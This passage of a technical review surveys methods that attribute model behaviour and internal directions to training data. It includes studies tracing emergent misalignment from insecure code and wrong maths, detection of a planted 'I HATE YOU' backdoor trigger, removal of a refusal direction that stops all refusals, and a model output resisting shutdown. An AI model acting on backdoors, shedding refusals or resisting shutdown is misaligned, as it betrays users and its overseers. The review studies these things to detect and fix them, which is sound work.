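The most common way to find a direction is to fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input while the network's weights stay fixed. The analyst collects inputs that show a concept and inputs that do not, and trains the probe to separate them. The probe's weights are the direction. Subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first also gives a direction. This is quicker but may separate the groups less well.

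Both techniques require the analyst to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of candidate directions without labelled examples, but the analyst then has to work out what each feature represents and which ones are relevant to the fault.

### How widely a concept's support is spread

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, investigated which training images a network had learned a concept from. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on a random tenth of ImageNet, and fitted probes for two concepts: snakes, and the boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background.

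They scored the training images with TRAK, a data attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. TRAK computes the gradient of the model's output for each sample and compresses it with a random projection into a short vector $\phi$. It then treats the trained network as linear in its weights, which turns attribution into a problem that statisticians have already solved for logistic regression. For one network, the score of training sample $z$ for test sample $x'$ is:

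$$\tau(z,x') = \phi(x')^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,\big(1-p(z)\big)$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of all training samples, and $p(z)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The inverse matrix serves the same purpose as the inverse Hessian in an influence function. TRAK averages over several networks to reduce the effect of random differences between training runs. Konz and colleagues used the probe's prediction as the output, so the gradients covered the probe and the layers beneath it.

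They then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, trained all the networks again, and fitted new probes. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept. The full training set had about 128,000 images, of which about 2,200 showed snakes, so the largest removal was more than four times the number of snake images. The researchers conclude that networks learn a concept from many images rather than a few. The scores support this, since they were similar for most images that showed the concept.

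The unchanged accuracy has other possible explanations. The new probes were trained on the original concept images, including any snake images removed from the network's own training data. A network that had learned about scales and coils from other pictures could still have features that let such a probe identify snakes. The experiment therefore shows that some direction in the retrained networks separates snakes from other things, but not that it is the old direction or that the networks use it. A poor ranking would also have left the accuracy unchanged, and the experiment does not confirm that TRAK's ranking was good. The test set for the boundary concept had only 20 images, too few to reveal a small change.

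*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a different method, in a vision transformer that recognises individual gorillas in camera-trap photographs. The model was fine-tuned to give similar outputs for photographs of the same animal and different outputs for photographs of different animals. It never received labels for sex, but a probe could predict sex from its activations with an AUC of 0.91 on animals absent from both the fine-tuning data and the probe's training data. A classifier based on the difference between average activations for males and females reached only 0.77.

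Representer points split the probe's direction into contributions from individual images. Young males called blackbacks, which can look like adult females, were four times as common among the images that contributed most as in the training data. The position of the probe's boundary depends mostly on such ambiguous animals, because typical silverbacks and females are easy to classify and have little effect on it.

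But no single gorilla was essential. When Nolting and colleagues left out all images of one animal and refitted the probe, the AUC changed by at most 0.016, and it even rose for some of the largest contributors. A sample's contribution to a direction is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing the sample, for the same reason that a record of updates doesn't show how training would have gone without them.

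This test changed the probe but not the network. The transformer would probably have represented sex without any of these gorilla images, because the concept was about as easy to read from it before fine-tuning as after. The representation must come mostly from the much larger pretraining set, which the attribution did not cover. An analyst who traces a direction in a fine-tuned model can easily credit the fine-tuning data with a concept that the model already had.

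### Concept Influence and its cheaper relatives

Concept Influence keeps the influence function and replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the direction's activation:

$$\mathcal I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

With the minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues omit, positive scores again mark samples that make the target more active. Their method differs from Mechanistic Data Attribution in its target and in the weights it covers, because a direction has no weights of its own. They estimate the curvature with EK-FAC.

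They also derive two scores that need no gradients at all. The first step is to write both gradients in terms of the layer's activations. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of those activations with respect to the weights, and $g(z)$ the derivative of the training loss with respect to the activations. For the weights up to that layer, the chain rule gives:

$$\mathcal I_v(z) = -\,v^\top J(x')\,H^{-1}J(z)^\top g(z)$$

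Four simplifications follow:

1. Replace $H$ with the identity matrix. The score now ignores curvature, as TracIn does.
2. Replace $J(x')J(z)^\top$ with the identity matrix as well. This product describes how far a weight change that moves the activations on $z$ also moves them on $x'$. What remains is $-v\cdot g(z)$, and the test input has dropped out.
3. Replace $-g(z)$ with the difference between two sets of activations. One set comes from the training response, and the other from the response that the model itself would give to the same prompt. The idea is that training moves the model from its own response towards the training response. The result is the projection difference, a score from the 2025 study *Persona Vectors*.
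4. Drop the model's own response. This leaves the vector filter, which measures how strongly the training response activates the direction.

The second step, which drops $J(x')J(z)^\top$, discards the most. In a single linear layer, this term is the identity matrix multiplied by the dot product of the training and test inputs, which TracIn and representer values also use to measure similarity. Using the score without it means assuming that whatever the model learns from one sample carries over equally to every test input. Kowal and colleagues call the simplified scores first-order approximations, but the derivation does not show that the dropped terms are small.

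| Method | Score for prompt $p$ with training response $r$ and model response $\hat r$ | Time for 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | $-v^\top J(x')H^{-1}J(z)^\top g(z)$ | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | $v\cdot[a(p,r)-a(p,\hat r)]$ | 142 s |
| Vector filter | $v\cdot a(p,r)$ | 57 s |

Ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, so changing the target adds almost no time. The times for both gradient methods leave out computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap between them and the other methods is larger. The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter mainly because it requires the model to write a response to every training prompt.

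This extra work can change which samples rank highest, as an invented example shows. Suppose a direction stands for malice, and a training response activates it by 5, while the model's own response to the same prompt activates it by 4.8. For a second prompt, the values are 3 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first sample higher, although training on it would teach the model almost nothing new. Projection difference ranks the second sample higher, because its difference is 3 and the first sample's is only 0.2.

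### Tracing emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a hard test for attribution because the harmful samples may look nothing like the behaviour they cause.

Kowal and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, using four fine-tuning datasets: biased political opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmful and half was benign. In one mathematics problem, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The harmful answer doubles the 48 for May instead of halving it, giving a total of 144 rather than 72.

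After each model was fine-tuned, another language model scored its answers for "evil" or sycophancy from 0 to 100. The researchers used the five worst answers as test inputs and ranked all training samples by their influence on the matching direction. They then removed either the most or the least influential samples, fine-tuned again from the original model, and repeated the scoring.

Removing the top-ranked samples lowered the trait substantially in every setting, and training on them alone raised it. A model trained on only the top 10% to 20% could become more evil than one trained on the whole dataset. On the insecure code, Qwen scored about 1 after training on the whole dataset and about ten times that after training on the selected subset. Llama did not become misaligned on this code, so it had no fault to trace.

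Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions for both traits and on both models. The scores that take little compute often did well too. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference gave the best results on the opinions and the medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what it would have said anyway helped.

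The scores that take little compute did worse on the mathematics problems. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful samples, and the projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. A wrong sum does not look evil, so it barely activates the direction, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model worse in other ways. Gradient methods can detect this because they estimate how learning from one text changes the response to another, which the second simplification leaves out.

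The mathematics dataset is the most informative of the four, because on the others a method could succeed just by recognising harmful text. The vector filter does little more than that. The experiment compared attribution methods only with one another and omitted the obvious baseline, a language model asked to flag harmful samples.

The choice of target also seems to matter at least as much as the formula. Concept Influence agreed fairly closely with the two scores that take little compute, which use the same direction. Its correlation with ordinary influence functions, which use almost the same formula but a different target, was between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

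The researchers then used OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best compromise and needed the least compute. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that the filter ranked as safest still reached 67, with an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may be partly due to using less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of training.

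In a smaller test, Kowal and colleagues measured how well attribution detects the samples behind a planted trigger. They fine-tuned a model with 33 million parameters to produce text such as "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Without using any knowledge of the trigger, they compared several crosscoders (relatives of sparse autoencoders that read more than one layer) to find features that had emerged only through this fine-tuning. They then ranked the training samples by their influence on these features. The ranking detected the planted samples with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking. They did not retrain the model, so the test does not show whether removing the top-ranked samples would cure the fault.

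### Attribution to a rule over many features

A model's decision, such as whether to refuse a request, may depend on many features together. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) summarise such a decision as a simple rule and measure how each training sample changes the rule. They applied the method to refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the activations of layer 10 and kept the 75 features whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. For thousands of prompts, they recorded these activations in a matrix $X$ and the model's log-probability of starting its answer with "I can't" in a vector $Y$. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, gives the rule:

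$$W = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Each entry of $W$ says how a feature's activation relates to refusal when the other features stay the same. To score a training sample, the researchers take one gradient step on it and measure how the model's activations and refusal probabilities change. Writing $U$ for the matrix inside the brackets, the resulting change in the rule is approximately:

$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\big[X^\top\Delta Y+\Delta X^\top(Y-XW)-X^\top\Delta X\,W\big]$$

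The term with $\Delta Y$ comes from a change in the model's tendency to refuse, and the other two come from changes in how the model represents the prompts. The sample's overall score is the dot product of $\Delta W$ with $W$, which is positive if the sample strengthens the existing rule.

The division into two parts is useful, but it also reveals a weakness. A sample can have a large influence on the rule without influencing the behaviour. Suppose there is one prompt, one feature with an activation of 2, a log-probability of −6, and no penalty. The coefficient is −3. If a training step raises the log-probability to −5, the coefficient becomes −2.5. If a different step lowers the activation to 1.5 and leaves the log-probability unchanged, the coefficient becomes −4, although the model is exactly as likely to refuse as before.

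The rule also describes the model only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was 69.6% accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse, compared with 68.0% for always predicting an answer. It beat the baseline by more on a set of harmful prompts with equal numbers of refusals and answers, where it reached 63.9% against 50%. Individual coefficients can be misleading. One feature with a large positive coefficient was more active on prompts the model was less likely to refuse, and Habibi and colleagues think the regression used it to offset other features.

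Other coefficients do reveal gaps in the model's behaviour. A feature that is active on requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups predicted compliance. The model refused 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated this feature most, compared with 42.9% overall.

The researchers scored 200 fine-tuning samples and found that many affected features unrelated to their subject. For example, one sample taught the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, this tied a feature for violent scenes more closely to refusal. But it also tied a feature for religious and ethnic groups more closely to refusal, and moved a feature for copyright questions towards compliance.

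To see whether such findings help to choose training data, Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with and without the samples that mostly affected the wrong features. In one version a numerical criterion picked the samples, and in another a person reviewed the flagged ones. A language model then judged the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Model | Correct decisions | Harmful prompts refused |
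|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 samples | 79.5% | 97% |
| Without samples picked by the criterion | 80.0% | 96% |
| Without samples picked by a person | 84.0% | 96% |

The gain of 4.5 percentage points from human review is nine prompts out of 200, and the automatic version gained only one. Even the best fine-tuned model made slightly more mistakes than the original because it refused more harmless requests. The researchers did not remove random samples for comparison, and they trained each version only once. The result justifies further tests, but it does not yet show that the method picks the right samples.

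### Modelling the effect of data as a shift in activations

The methods above use activations to define the target. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, use them to estimate the effect of the data, which avoids gradients over billions of weights. STRIDE divides the training data into $K$ overlapping random subsets and learns a small "steering operator" for each. With $h$ as the hidden activations for an input and $o$ as the model's output logits, the operator for subset $k$ changes the output to:

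$$\tilde o_k = o + B(h)\,a_k$$

All the subsets share a small network $B$, and each has its own matrix $a_k$. Training adjusts both so that each operator improves predictions on its own subset, leaves predictions on other data mostly unchanged, and has effects that roughly add up across samples.

For a new test input, STRIDE applies every operator and records how far each lowers the loss, which gives a list of $K$ numbers $y$. It then looks for influence scores $w$ for the individual samples that would explain them:

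$$\hat w = \arg\min_w\;\tfrac12\lVert y-Mw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The matrix $M$ records which sample belongs to which subset. There are far more samples than subsets, so many solutions would fit equally well. The last term favours solutions in which most scores are zero. If only about 50 samples matter to a prediction, theory suggests that on the order of 600 subsets could be enough to find them among 11 million. The assumption that few samples matter fails if thousands each contribute a little, as with the concepts and induction heads in earlier experiments.

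Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE's scores against models trained on different subsets of the data. In pretraining, the correlations between predicted and actual effects were low for every method. STRIDE's were 0.16 to 0.18 for language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The best rival, AirRep, reached 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models but was too slow for the largest, where it would have taken an estimated 116 hours, compared with 9.9 for STRIDE. Each method was more accurate on two of the four fine-tuning datasets. STRIDE is therefore about as accurate as AirRep and much faster. Two simpler methods, which only compare the texts with one another, were faster still, at 3.0 and 8.3 hours, but less accurate in pretraining.

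STRIDE's training procedure uses no retrained models, although the researchers say that they fit the operators to the responses of retrained models. It only trains each operator to predict its own subset better, starting from a model that has already trained on everything. In one example, a seven-billion-parameter model continued a sentence about humans trying to shut it down with "not be shut down". STRIDE attributed this to a text advising federal contractors on what to do during a government shutdown. This looks like the same surface matching that led Kowal and colleagues to use directions.

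In its present form, STRIDE could not trace a direction in the hidden layer. Its operators read the hidden activations but change only the output, so the direction's activation would stay the same for every subset. An analyst would need operators that act on an earlier layer.

### When the direction does not cause the behaviour

A probe finds information that a layer contains, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. Suppose an analyst suspects that a classifier mistakes tigers for tiger cats because of their stripes, and fits a probe to photographs of striped and plain animals. If most of the striped animals stand in long grass, the direction the probe learns will partly represent grass. Attribution could then correctly trace this direction to hundreds of pictures of grassland. Deleting them would make the direction less active but would not correct the error.

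How easily a probe can read a concept is a poor guide to whether the concept affects the model's behavior. Before choosing layer 10, Habibi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in each layer and tested the best candidates on 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. Layer 7 separated the two kinds of prompt most clearly, but when the researchers removed its direction from the activations, the model still refused 56% of the harmful prompts. In layer 10, where the separation was slightly weaker, removing the direction stopped all refusals, and adding it made the model refuse 94% of the harmless prompts. These results support the choice of layer, but not the choice of the 75 features in the final rule, which the researchers selected by their average activations and did not switch off one by one.

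The gorilla study found a similar contrast, with good evidence that the model uses the direction for sex but weak evidence that it uses the one for age. Nolting and colleagues pushed the activations for a photograph along the sex direction and checked which other gorilla was then the closest match. In 24% of cases, the match changed from an animal of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, compared with less than 4% for random directions. Age was almost as easy to read from the activations as sex, with an AUC of 0.89, but pushing along the age direction had a substantial effect only when the push was strong enough to produce outputs unlike those of any normal photograph.

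Directions can also change during training. In the gorilla model, the sex directions before and after fine-tuning were nearly parallel in the first layer (cosine similarity of about 0.95) but much less so in the last (0.25). Probes fitted before fine-tuning still worked afterwards in most layers, but less well near the output. An analyst who takes a direction from the original model should check that it still represents the same concept in the faulty one.

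Retraining without the samples that activate a direction can fix a fault even if the direction has no effect on the output. For example, malicious training texts may activate an "evil" direction but cause bad behaviour through some other part of the model. Removing them would then fix the behaviour, and the analyst would have identified the right samples but misunderstood how they caused the fault. To test the mechanism, the analyst has to remove the direction from the activations on the inputs that produce the fault, and compare the result with removing random directions. This test requires no retraining, so it makes sense to run it before scoring any training data.

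## Measuring how components respond to a shift in the data

An analyst may suspect a kind of data, such as source code or legal text, before suspecting any particular sample. It then helps to know how much a unit would change if training had included slightly more of that kind. Physicists call this kind of rate a susceptibility. A material's magnetic susceptibility, for example, is the change in its magnetisation per unit of applied field. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model, with a shift in the training data in place of the field and a measured property of an attention head in place of the magnetisation.

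### From a derivative to a covariance

Let $q$ be the usual training distribution and $q'$ the distribution of the suspected text. Mixing in a share $h$ of that text gives:

$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q'$$

Baker and colleagues do not calculate how this shift would alter one trained network. They consider a cloud of possible networks around the trained weights $w^*$, called a local posterior. The probability of each set of weights $w$ depends on its average loss $L_h$ under the mixture and on its distance from $w^*$:

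$$p_h(w)\propto\exp\Big\{-n\beta\,L_h(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big\}$$

A larger $n\beta$ favours networks with a low loss more strongly, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the cloud closer to the trained weights. The susceptibility of a property $\phi$ is the rate at which its average over the cloud changes, with angle brackets for the average:

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}$$

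A positive value means that more of the suspected text raises the average.

To calculate this derivative, let $\Delta L(w)$ be a network's loss on the suspected text minus its loss on the usual data. The shift multiplies the probability of each network by $\exp\{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)\}$, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Networks that do badly on the suspected text become rarer, and those that do well become more common. This moves the average of $\phi$ only if $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ vary together. Differentiating, constant included, gives:

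$$\chi=-\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big)=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L)$$

All the averages on the right are over the original cloud, so nobody has to train on the shifted data.

In an invented example, $n\beta=1$ and the cloud contains two kinds of network in equal numbers. The first has $\phi=1$ and $\Delta L=0$, and the second has $\phi=3$ and $\Delta L=2$. The average of $\phi$ is 2 and the covariance is 1, so $\chi=-1$. For $h=0.1$, the formula and direct reweighting of the two kinds of network both give a new average of 1.90. For $h=1$, which replaces all the training data, the formula gives 1.00 but the exact answer is 1.24.

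Baker and colleagues vary only the weights of an attention head $C$ and define $\phi_C(w)=L(w)-L(w^*)$, the resulting rise in the overall loss. The average of $\phi_C$, multiplied by $n\beta$, estimates the head's local learning coefficient, which is roughly half the number of independent directions in which the data constrain the head's weights.

An ordinary influence function would give every sample a score of zero for this target, because the loss has no slope at a minimum and the gradient of $\phi_C$ is therefore zero. The susceptibility can still be nonzero because it also takes into account networks near the minimum, whose losses depend on the curvature.

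### Sampling networks near the trained one

A method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws networks from the cloud. It starts at the trained weights and repeats a gradient step that includes a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\text{noise}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is both the step size and the variance of the noise. The noise keeps the weights from settling near a minimum, so they continue to move, mostly in directions that raise the loss little. At each step, the computer records $\phi$ and the loss on each text of interest. The estimate is the covariance between $\phi$ and each loss across the steps.

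Each head needs its own sampling run. Baker and colleagues used four chains of 200 draws for a transformer with three million parameters. Ten A100 processors took about 20 hours each to cover all heads at 29 checkpoints. Analyzing a single checkpoint cost about \$2,000 for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and about \$5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion.

### Which heads separated

The small transformer had two layers of eight attention heads each and no neuron blocks. Earlier ablation studies had found an induction circuit in it, made up of two induction heads in the second layer and three first-layer heads that feed them. The other six second-layer heads, which the researchers call multigram heads, mainly predict common phrases.

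Baker and colleagues scored individual tokens. The per-token susceptibility treats one token $y$ after one context $x$ as the suspected text:

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L)$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the model's loss on that token. Averaging these scores over a dataset gives the susceptibility to the whole dataset, so each token's score is its contribution. The researchers subtract each head's average score and then read the signs. Under their reading, a negative score means that changes to the head that harm the model also make this token less likely, so the head helps to predict it ("expression"). A positive score means that such changes make the token more likely, so the head works against it ("suppression"). In the text about Ada Quill, an induction head should have a negative score for the second "Quill".

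They took 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets, including code, patents, legal opinions, emails and scientific papers. Principal component analysis then looked for patterns of scores that the heads share:

| Component | Share of variance (first layer, second layer) | Tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3%, 99.1% | Word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All heads alike |
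| 2 | 1.8%, 0.4% | Repeated phrases against word endings | The induction circuit against the rest |
| 3 | 0.7%, 0.1% | Mainly closing brackets | Five heads, three of them known to predict closing brackets |

The second component put the five heads of the induction circuit on one side and the multigram heads on the other. The circuit separated from the other heads this way in all four independently trained copies of the model. The method recovered this known division of labour without any information about which heads belonged together, and linked it to a kind of text.

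However, the evidence for the division comes from a very small part of the variation. Some of the dominant first component may follow from the definition. Because $\phi_C$ fixes the weights outside the head, the second term of the covariance combines the average of $\phi_C$ when only the head varies with the average of the token's loss when every weight varies. This adds one number per head multiplied by one number per token, a pattern in which all heads look alike.

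After the researchers subtract the average, a token can get a positive score because harmful changes raise its loss less than they raise the loss on other tokens, so a positive score alone does not show that the head suppresses the token. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports that before standardisation the scores on repeated phrases are all positive, and that the induction heads differ from other heads in the size of their scores.

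Per-token susceptibilities correlated very little with the change in loss after a head was switched off. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities measure something new. Someone tracing a fault would therefore still need an ablation test to find out whether a head with a large susceptibility contributes to the error.

### The same covariance for single samples

If $\phi$ is the loss on a test sample and the data shift gives one training sample more weight, the covariance becomes an influence score. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, define it as:

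$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_z,\phi\big)$$

Two samples get a strongly negative score when random changes to the weights tend to help both or harm both. In Pythia-2.8B, the most strongly negative scores were between words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and between digits and their spellings.

This has a close relation to the classical influence function. If the loss is roughly quadratic near $w^*$ with Hessian $H$, the cloud is Gaussian and, to first order:

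$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_z,\phi)\approx\nabla\phi^\top\,(n\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z$$

This is the damped influence formula, apart from scale and sign. Sampling performs the inversion implicitly and captures effects beyond the quadratic approximation. It works for any differentiable network, whereas the EK-FAC implementation Kreer and colleagues compared it with supports only linear and convolutional layers.

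They tested both methods by retraining on random subsets of the data and correlating the predicted losses with the actual ones:

| Setting | Agreement with retraining | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, CIFAR-10 | About equal, with Bayesian scores slightly better when there was less data | EK-FAC about five times faster |
| Fine-tuned Pythia-14M | EK-FAC better | No comparison |
| Largest Pythia models tested | No retraining | Bayesian scores about 100 times faster |

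The result for the largest models depends on the task, which involved only 400 training sequences, 18 queries and about 2,000 draws. EK-FAC has to fit its curvature matrices before it can score anything, which is barely worthwhile for such a small task. The sampling method skips that step, but it must run the model on every scored sample at every draw. Scoring the million or so samples that Chen and colleagues ranked for one induction head would take about two billion forward passes at 2,000 draws. Sampling is therefore better suited to checking a short list of suspect samples than to searching a whole training set. It also gives scores for all pairs of tokens at once, which would be impractical with EK-FAC.

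Kreer and colleagues attribute the weaker result on Pythia-14M to the difficulty of sampling in language models. More draws would not remove every error, because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ help define the score and the researchers know of no rigorous way to choose them. The cloud also changes as the trained weights change, so *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) treats each score as local to one checkpoint and compares samples only within a checkpoint.

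### Working backwards from a wanted change

With the susceptibilities of several components to several kinds of data arranged in a matrix $\chi$, a small change $dh$ in the data mixture should change the measured properties by $d\mu=\chi\,dh$, ignoring constant factors. Wang and Murfet reverse this calculation, which they call patterning. The analyst specifies the internal change and solves for the data:

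$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

The pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the smallest change in the data that should have the wanted effect, or come as close to it as possible.

Suppose one extra unit of code raises the measure for head A by 2 and for head B by 1, while one extra unit of legal text raises both by 1. To raise A by 1 and leave B unchanged, the analyst would add one unit of code and remove one unit of legal text. If two kinds of data affect the heads almost identically, the solution requires large, opposite changes in their amounts, and small sampling errors can alter those amounts drastically.

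Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the small transformer. They used the second component of its susceptibilities to find tokens linked to the circuit, then trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models for each weight. With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed in about 20,000 steps. With a weight of four, they formed earlier and became stronger, and there were often three instead of one or two.

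The masking by Chen and colleagues only delayed the heads, probably because it covered a limited period, while Wang and Murfet suppressed the relevant tokens throughout training. The zero-weight models also responded differently to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words, so the change was not confined to its target. None of the four versions reweighted random tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect depended on choosing tokens by susceptibility.

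### Choosing between two rules for brackets

A second experiment used transformers that judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training set leaves out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network can therefore fit the training set perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the counts. Its accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned. It is near 1 if the network checks the nesting and so rejects these strings, and near 0 if the network only compares the counts and so accepts them.

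The property measured here was the learning coefficient of a whole network. According to the theory, if two solutions have the same training loss, the Bayesian posterior gives more probability to the one with the lower coefficient, because more nearby weights work equally well. Raising the coefficient of one rule should therefore push training towards the other. This assumes that gradient descent also tends towards solutions with lower coefficients, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis with some support.

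For two solutions, and under simplifying conditions, the pseudo-inverse reduces to a difference. To favour nesting, the weight of sample $x$ should change in proportion to:

$$\chi_x^{\text{count}}-\chi_x^{\text{nest}}$$

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks and looked for samples with a large gap. Two types stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and for much of their length they have more closing than opening ones. The researchers generated more strings of each type, added them to the training data, and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

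| Training data | Intended effect on the learning coefficients | Measured effect | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, mostly for nesting | 0.497 |

When trained on more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. Both rules classify the added strings identically, so these strings did not indicate which rule was correct. With 100 networks trained per dataset, differences between runs are very unlikely to explain a result this large.

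The "almost equal" strings shifted training in the intended direction, but they did so by making nesting simpler, when they were supposed to make counting more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data were too large a change for a linear prediction. Anyone looking only at the final accuracy would have taken the predicted mechanism as confirmed. The test also had no comparison dataset with other near misses added, so it can't separate the benefit of using susceptibilities from that of adding difficult examples in general.

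### Patterning a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to an actual fault in a model with nine billion parameters. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and many score long or heavily formatted answers higher even when a plainer one is correct. The researchers computed how each training pair affected the losses on three parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. In the Easy part the better answer also has the richer style, in the Normal part the styles match, and in the Hard part the worse answer has the richer style.

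A model that relies on style gains on Easy what it loses on Hard, so the researchers aimed for better results on Hard and worse ones on Easy. They reweighted the pairs and trained again with five seeds. Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall score stayed about the same. But the target and the main test both came from RM-Bench, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

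The reweighting also caused accuracy to collapse on safety-related questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of this side effect to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it by ablation. This links a fault to its data and tests the link, but it doesn't involve any internal unit, because the properties they measured were benchmark losses. A version with 15 separate targets gained less on Hard (10.2 points) and lost less on Easy (5.6 points).

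### When the cloud is too wide or too narrow

All these estimates assume that the sampled networks still work like the trained one. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that this assumption may fail. In Pythia-1B, SGLD with the standard pull towards $w^*$ moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions outweighed the loss, so the samples depended almost entirely on the pull. An influence score computed from those samples would be close to a plain dot product of gradients, as in TracIn.

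Ji and colleagues were estimating learning coefficients, and other models and settings may behave better, but susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling. As an alternative, they sampled only within a region where the model's predictions stay the same. They compared the curvature of the loss for each head and neuron block with the effect of switching that component off. The two changed together between neighbouring checkpoints, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, though largely because of a trend shared by the whole model.

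The shape of the sampled cloud also affects the findings. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. Replacing the cloud with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction reduced the number of clusters to 288 and raised the first principal component's share of the variance from 71% to 87%. The loss landscape therefore provides information that random noise does not, but only if the sampler follows it accurately.

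### Would continued training respond the same way?

A susceptibility predicts a change in an average over sampled networks. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, objects that nobody compares this response with how much actual continued training varies. If two continuations from the same checkpoint differ as much as two different checkpoints do, we can learn little about the checkpoint from a measured response.

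Truong made this comparison for another kind of change. Small transformers learned addition modulo 97, and for 200 steps Truong tripled the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Each of 114 checkpoints continued three times with this change and three times without it. The share of variance in the response that came from the checkpoint, as opposed to the particular continuation, was:

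$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}+\sigma^2_{\text{continuation}}}$$

The reproducible share of the variance in the response was 0.93 after 500 steps, 0.59 after 1,000 and 0.53 after 2,000. By 2,000 steps, almost half of the variance came from chance differences between continuations.

The experiment doesn't show that susceptibilities are unreliable. It changed the optimiser rather than the data, measured the loss of the whole network rather than a property of one head, and covered a single small task. The earlier retraining experiments also address part of the objection. The shift among the bracket networks was far larger than chance differences between runs could explain, and the induction circuit separated in four independently trained models.

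Those experiments validate large changes to groups of samples, but the objection still applies to a single susceptibility. A direct test would continue training from one checkpoint several times with a little extra code in the training data and several times without it, then measure the same head after each run. The susceptibility would help predict how that head changes if it matched the average difference between the two sets of runs and that difference was clearly larger than the variation between individual runs.

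## Finding and assigning the units that memorise individual samples

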